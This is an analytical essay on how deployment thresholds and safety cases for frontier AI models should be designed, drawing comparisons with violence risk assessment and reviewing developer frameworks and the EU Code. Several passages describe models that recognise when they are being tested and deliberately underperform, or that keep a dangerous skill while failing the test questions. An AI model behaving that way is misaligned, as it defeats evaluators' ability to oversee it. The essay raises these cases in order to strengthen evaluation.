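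A fixed rule can be useful even if it predicts no better than judgement, because it makes it harder for people to change their minds when a decision becomes expensive. Critics of the rewrite are mostly defending this advantage. Studies of overrides show that people with discretion tend to use it in ways that protect themselves. The critics have the better argument on this point, because a threshold chosen two years before a product launch, even if badly placed, was not chosen to let that launch go ahead.

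### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has kept its thresholds and added structured arguments. In September 2026, it rated Astra Critical, which brought stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, which already use them, because models gain unexpected abilities at each new level.

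OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases into the company's process. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Safeguards differ by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

A safety case is most useful for exposing assumptions. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If a single cause can defeat all of them, such as a model that recognises when someone is watching it, the chance could be as high as 10%. A developer that only announces a "very low" risk could be relying on either calculation. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are independent, and a reviewer can challenge that argument.

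A safety case should make a developer consider each way the model could cause harm before reaching a conclusion, much as structured professional judgement does for a clinician assessing a person's risk of violence. But psychologists have tested the HCR-20 against the behaviour of thousands of people after their release. No one has a comparable set of past safety cases for AI models, some right and some wrong, to show what a bad one looks like.

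### Decisions that no threshold required

Some of Anthropic's strictest decisions in 2026 did not come from its thresholds. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from general release. Selected organisations got access so they could fix weaknesses in their own software first. The policy then in force would have allowed a release, because version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations. The old policy had listed them only as an area under assessment.

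This is about as clear a broken-leg case as AI policy has produced. Anthropic's list of thresholds left out the ability that mattered most in this model, and its staff noticed. A company that followed the list mechanically would have released the model. The decision also shows the weakness of relying on judgement, because nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing it too.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Releases would resume once the classifiers had improved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the announcement but conflates the pause with a separate decision to delay the initial training of the next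 model by at least six weeks. That delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the training delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

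These decisions count against the prediction that a company with flexible rules will always give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier, which was an awkward time to hold back products. But the test was not severe. The shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic was also under pressure to be cautious. Protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

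Outsiders also can't tell when the release pause should end. Amodei did not say what standard the classifiers had missed, or by how much. If Anthropic resumes releases in January, it could be because the classifiers reached the standard or because the company lowered it.

Amodei wants the law to provide some of the firmness that Anthropic gave up in its own policy. He is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but is keener on letting the government block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment, since a law would bind its American competitors too.

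Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government that power but expects constant disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle whether a particular model is safe. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. His group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. An inspector could check compliance with a cap without judging a company's safety argument, but the cap would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research.

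## How should a deployment threshold be designed in light of this?

Whoever sets a deployment threshold should start with the harm they want to prevent and the decision the threshold will trigger. They can then state openly how bad they judge each kind of mistake to be, work out the cutoff from that judgement, and publish how often the test is wrong. Most developers' frameworks describe a worrying level of capability but leave out both the judgement and the error rates.

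### The procedure

Each of these eight steps responds to a problem that researchers have found in violence risk assessment or in AI testing:

1. Name the harm and the decision. Men with similar VRAG scores reoffended at rates from 29% to 80% in different studies, partly because the studies counted different things over different periods.
2. State how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Philadelphia's murder forecast was worse than flagging nobody, and we can tell only because the probation department had stated its ratio.
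3. Derive the cutoff from that ratio. For a typical violence tool, the best cutoff can flag 12% of future offenders at a ratio of 1 and 97% at a ratio of 10, so a cutoff borrowed from someone with other values can be badly wrong.
4. Publish error rates from models whose capability is already known. In a 2023 review, most studies of violence tools reported only the AUC, so users didn't know how many mistakes to expect.
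5. Report the uncertainty, and apply the safeguard to any model in a band around the cutoff. Florida's courts refused to consider other evidence about a man whose IQ score was one point too high, well within the test's margin of error.
6. Have someone independent do the scoring. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them scored the same files about three points higher than experts who thought the defence had.
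7. Fix a date for review. Virginia wrote a Static-99 score into law, and the tool's developers later changed how it scores age.
8. Record forecasts so that other people can check them. Experts expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed in the Active Site laboratory trial, and 5% did.

### From a harm to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues give an example of the first step. Someone deciding whether to allow a model's release is worried that it might help software developers attack critical infrastructure, mainly developers who already work there. These developers can program and know their employer's systems, so testing the model on basic programming, or on finding public information about the target, would show little about the danger. But they may not know how to get from one computer to others on the network. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold at which the model can write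 code that spreads this way and will probably evade standard security software.

Gekker and colleagues also advise settling any disagreement about a threshold while designing the test, because a dispute does much more damage once the results are in and everyone knows which answer would delay the product.

A deployment threshold should define the harm as precisely as the capability. OpenAI uses two definitions of harm. Its Preparedness Framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while its Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. The smaller disaster is presumably much more likely, so OpenAI could truthfully call a model's risk low under the first definition but not the second.

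Stating the cost ratio is uncomfortable because it means saying how many harmless models a developer should restrict to avoid missing a dangerous one. But it is useful, because defining unacceptable risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept" (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

### The band around the cutoff

Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, the cutoff is 70, and a model's score varies between runs with a standard error of 4 points. If a model's true score is exactly 70, 5% of its results will fall below 63.4. A developer that wants to catch 95% of such models should therefore apply the safeguard to any model that scores above about 63.

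A model that scores between 63 and 70 gets the safeguard provisionally while the developer tests the model further. An uplift trial might then show that the model doesn't need the safeguard. The 95% figure is also a judgement, and it should be higher for a safeguard that causes little disruption than for one that stops a release.

The standard error covers only random variation, but weak elicitation lowers every score. If better tools and prompts have raised scores by five points on average in the past, the band should start at about 58.

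OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when the company can't rule out that the model has crossed it. This amounts to putting a band around the threshold without stating its width. The practice errs in the safer direction, but outsiders can't tell how much doubt triggers it. A stated width would prevent anyone from deciding in the week before a launch that a doubt has become too small to count.

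### Scoring, review and forecasts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors choose the measures themselves and not just check the ones a company prefers. It also recommends that companies disclose what they pay their auditors, and that people who move between an AI company and an auditor wait before starting work. These rules would make the new embedded assessors more independent, but the assessors would still depend on the company's honesty. The paper describes four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two unachievable for now.

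A finding needs more than a fixed review date, because AI systems can change within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. For example, a finding that a model can't guide a novice through a procedure might assume that the model has no access to laboratory software. If the developer adds that access in March, the finding lapses then, even if the next review is in June.

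Forecasts are useful only if they concern events common enough to check. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but a developer clearing a model can also forecast the chance that better elicitation will push the model past the cutoff within six months. Suppose it puts that chance at 5% for each of 20 models, and four of them cross. If 5% had been right and the models were independent, four or more would cross less than 2% of the time. The developer has probably been overconfident and should widen its band.

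### A two-stage example

In an invented example, a regulator is responsible for 40 models, 10 of which have a dangerous capability. Every model gets a cheap automated screen with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. On average, the screen flags 9.5 of the capable models and 12 of the other 30. Experts then give those 21.5 models an expensive full test with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

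Any model that the screen flags gets light safeguards, such as monitoring and filters for dangerous requests. If the full test also flags it, it gets heavy safeguards as well, and only vetted users can use it.

| | Capable models | Other models | Share that are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy safeguards | 8.1 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Light safeguards only | 1.4 | 10.8 | 12% |
| No added safeguards | 0.5 | 18.0 | 2.7% |

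On average, 1.9 of the 10 capable models don't get heavy safeguards, but 1.4 of these still get light ones. If the regulator had skipped the screen and given all 40 models the full test, it would have caught 8.5 capable models and wrongly flagged three others. The screen avoids nearly half of the expensive full tests and most of the false alarms, but it misses an additional 0.4 capable models on average.

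Suppose the regulator thinks that leaving a capable model without light safeguards is 20 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. It should then use light safeguards whenever the chance that a model is capable exceeds 4.8%. Suppose it also judges that the extra harm heavy safeguards would prevent is 3 times as bad as the extra burden they would put on users. The cutoff for heavy safeguards is then 25%. Every row of the table is consistent with both cutoffs.

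The result depends on the screen's sensitivity. If it were below 91%, more than 4.8% of the models the screen cleared would be capable, so the cleared models should have light safeguards too. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 91%, evaluators would need to test the screen on 32 independent capable models without a miss.

These figures also hold only if a capable model that gets past one test is no more likely to get past the other. If three of the 10 capable models recognised both tests and deliberately did badly, the screen would clear about 3.4 capable models instead of 0.5, and 16% of the models without safeguards would be capable. The regulator should then put light safeguards on all 40 models, whatever the screen finds. Even one model doing this would raise the share to 7.5%, which is enough to change the decision.

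The regulator could easily fail to notice that both tests share a blind spot. It might check the screen by giving the full test to some of the models the screen had cleared. The full test would catch most of the capable models in that sample if only the screen had the blind spot. But if both tests have it, the full test will miss the same three models, and the regulator will trust the screen more than before.

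Both tests can also wrongly flag the same harmless models, for example if questions from both have leaked into the training data. Up to three harmless models could then end up under heavy safeguards, instead of 1.2.

A regulator should therefore choose tests that are likely to fail for different reasons. A second set of exam questions adds little to the first. A trial in which novices use the model adds more, because the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Evaluators can also briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers, which may bring out a skill it was hiding.

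### What the EU Code and current frameworks require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this procedure. It sets out safety rules for developers who sign it. The rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

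| Step | What the Code asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm and the decision | Scenarios for each risk, and the safeguards that each level of risk would trigger | Little |
| State the cost ratio | A justification for accepting the remaining risk | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
| Derive the cutoff | Measurable levels of capability, including one the model has not reached | A calculation that links the levels to costs |
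| Publish error rates | Tests that are rigorous and reproducible | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Define a band | A safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" | The size of the margin |
| Use independent scorers | Outside evaluators with no financial dependence on the developer | Scorers who don't know whose model they are grading |
| Fix a review date | An updated report on the most capable models every six months, and a review of the framework every 12 | Little |
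| Record forecasts | Estimates of when the developer will reach the next level of risk | A published comparison with what happened |

Under these rules, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues also require an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is, but they accept a word such as "moderate", and nobody can check later whether that was right.

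CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets developers choose how much risk is acceptable but requires them to do so in advance, so they can't adjust the level just before a release. This keeps the main advantage of a fixed rule, but it doesn't prevent a developer from setting a very lenient one.

Developers' own frameworks have larger gaps. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score just over 50%.

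No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

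Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, so a company's real practice could be better or worse. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that still had fixed safety levels and a commitment to pause.

A later audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached similar conclusions. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. Reviewers found that thresholds were rarely numerical and that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Both audits assess frameworks under the same four headings, which makes their agreement slightly less impressive. The grades predate the embedded assessors who started work in the autumn.

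### What medicine's reporting rules would add

Since 2015, medicine has had a reporting standard for prediction models called TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Individual Prognosis or Diagnosis). It lists what researchers should report about how they built a model and how accurate it is. Fazel and Wolf drew on it for their guide to choosing a violence risk tool, and much of their advice would also apply to capability tests.

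They insist on a trial with new cases, and warn that splitting one sample at random doesn't count, because the two halves will be statistically alike. For a similar reason, a capability test that works on successive versions of one company's model still needs a trial on models that someone else trained differently.

Researchers should also fix their methods beforehand. Fazel and Wolf compare a researcher who changes the outcome after seeing the data to a gambler who loses a bet on a horse and says he meant the next race. An AI developer could do something similar by scoring a model on both its average answer and its best of 30, then deciding which score counts.

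Another of their rules is to have at least 10 people who were later violent for every variable researchers try, since some variables will seem to predict violence by chance. By that rule, evaluators with 10 capable models could try only one test. If they tried 20 and kept the one that separated the models best, its accuracy would probably be partly due to luck.

The EU Code is stricter than TRIPOD in one respect. It requires a developer's report to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can judge the results. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The Code also doesn't require figures for a test's discrimination and calibration, which TRIPOD treats as basic.

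A reporting standard for capability tests should at least require the sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff, with confidence intervals. It should also require the number of capable and incapable models behind those figures, and how evaluators determined which models were capable. Someone would have to enforce the standard. Eight years after the TRIPOD reporting standard appeared, Ogonah and colleagues found almost no calibration figures in studies of violence tools, although many of those studies were probably older than TRIPOD.

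### Would developers train their models to pass?

If the cutoff is public, a developer can train a model to score just below it. This is harmless if the training removes the dangerous skill, since that is what the threshold is for. The danger is that the model learns to fail the test's questions but keeps the skill.

The questions can stay secret even if the cutoff is public. But the developer often writes the test, so an outside body should also hold some questions that the developer has never seen, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a model gets 40% on the developer's questions and 60% on hidden ones of equal difficulty. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 100 questions in each set, but chance could easily explain it with only 33 in each.

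Secret cutoffs create a worse problem than training to the test. Evaluators can look for such training, but nobody outside the company can tell if it changes a secret cutoff.

### Are cost ratios for catastrophe just guesses?

They are guesses, but every cutoff implies one, whether or not the developer states it.

The guess often doesn't have to be very accurate. In the two-stage example, the regulator used a ratio of 20 for light safeguards, but any ratio between 7.6 and 36 would have led to the same decisions. For heavy safeguards it used 3, and any ratio between 0.15 and 7.6 would have given the same result. So people who disagree strongly about how bad a catastrophe would be may still agree on what to do with these 40 models.

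Sometimes the ratio does matter. If the regulator thought a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it could leave a model without light safeguards only if the model had less than a 0.1% chance of being capable. The screen would need a sensitivity of 99.8%, which nobody could demonstrate with the models that exist. A regulator with those values should skip the screen and put light safeguards on every model.

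A more serious worry is that a company guessing the ratio has the same reason to choose a low one as it has to produce low risk estimates. A public body should therefore set the ratio, or at least a range for it. As Koessler and colleagues note, American nuclear regulators have consulted the public on how much risk is acceptable, and AI regulators could do the same.

### Would a careful company only lose ground?

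Most of the procedure wouldn't slow a company down much. Stating a ratio, publishing error rates and recording forecasts take staff and computing power, but they don't keep a model off the market. The objection is much stronger against heavy safeguards and pauses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors do.

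The cost ratio can take competitors into account, because it should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If a rival's model would enable four-fifths of the same harm anyway, the regulator's ratio of 3 for heavy safeguards falls to 0.6, and the cutoff rises from 25% to about 63%. Models that both tests flagged have an 87% chance of being capable, so they should still get heavy safeguards. Competitors would have to enable about 95% of the same harm before heavy safeguards on these models stopped being worthwhile.

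But if every company makes this allowance for the others, they may all release models that none of them would release under a shared rule. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index criticised companies for making strict rules conditional on what competitors do, and the index warns of a race to the bottom. A regulator can avoid the problem by calculating the ratio as if every developer had to follow the same threshold.

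Current law does this only in part. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, and it may encourage them to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. If the law set a minimum for what a threshold must contain, including its error rates and the width of its band, a vague framework would itself be a violation.
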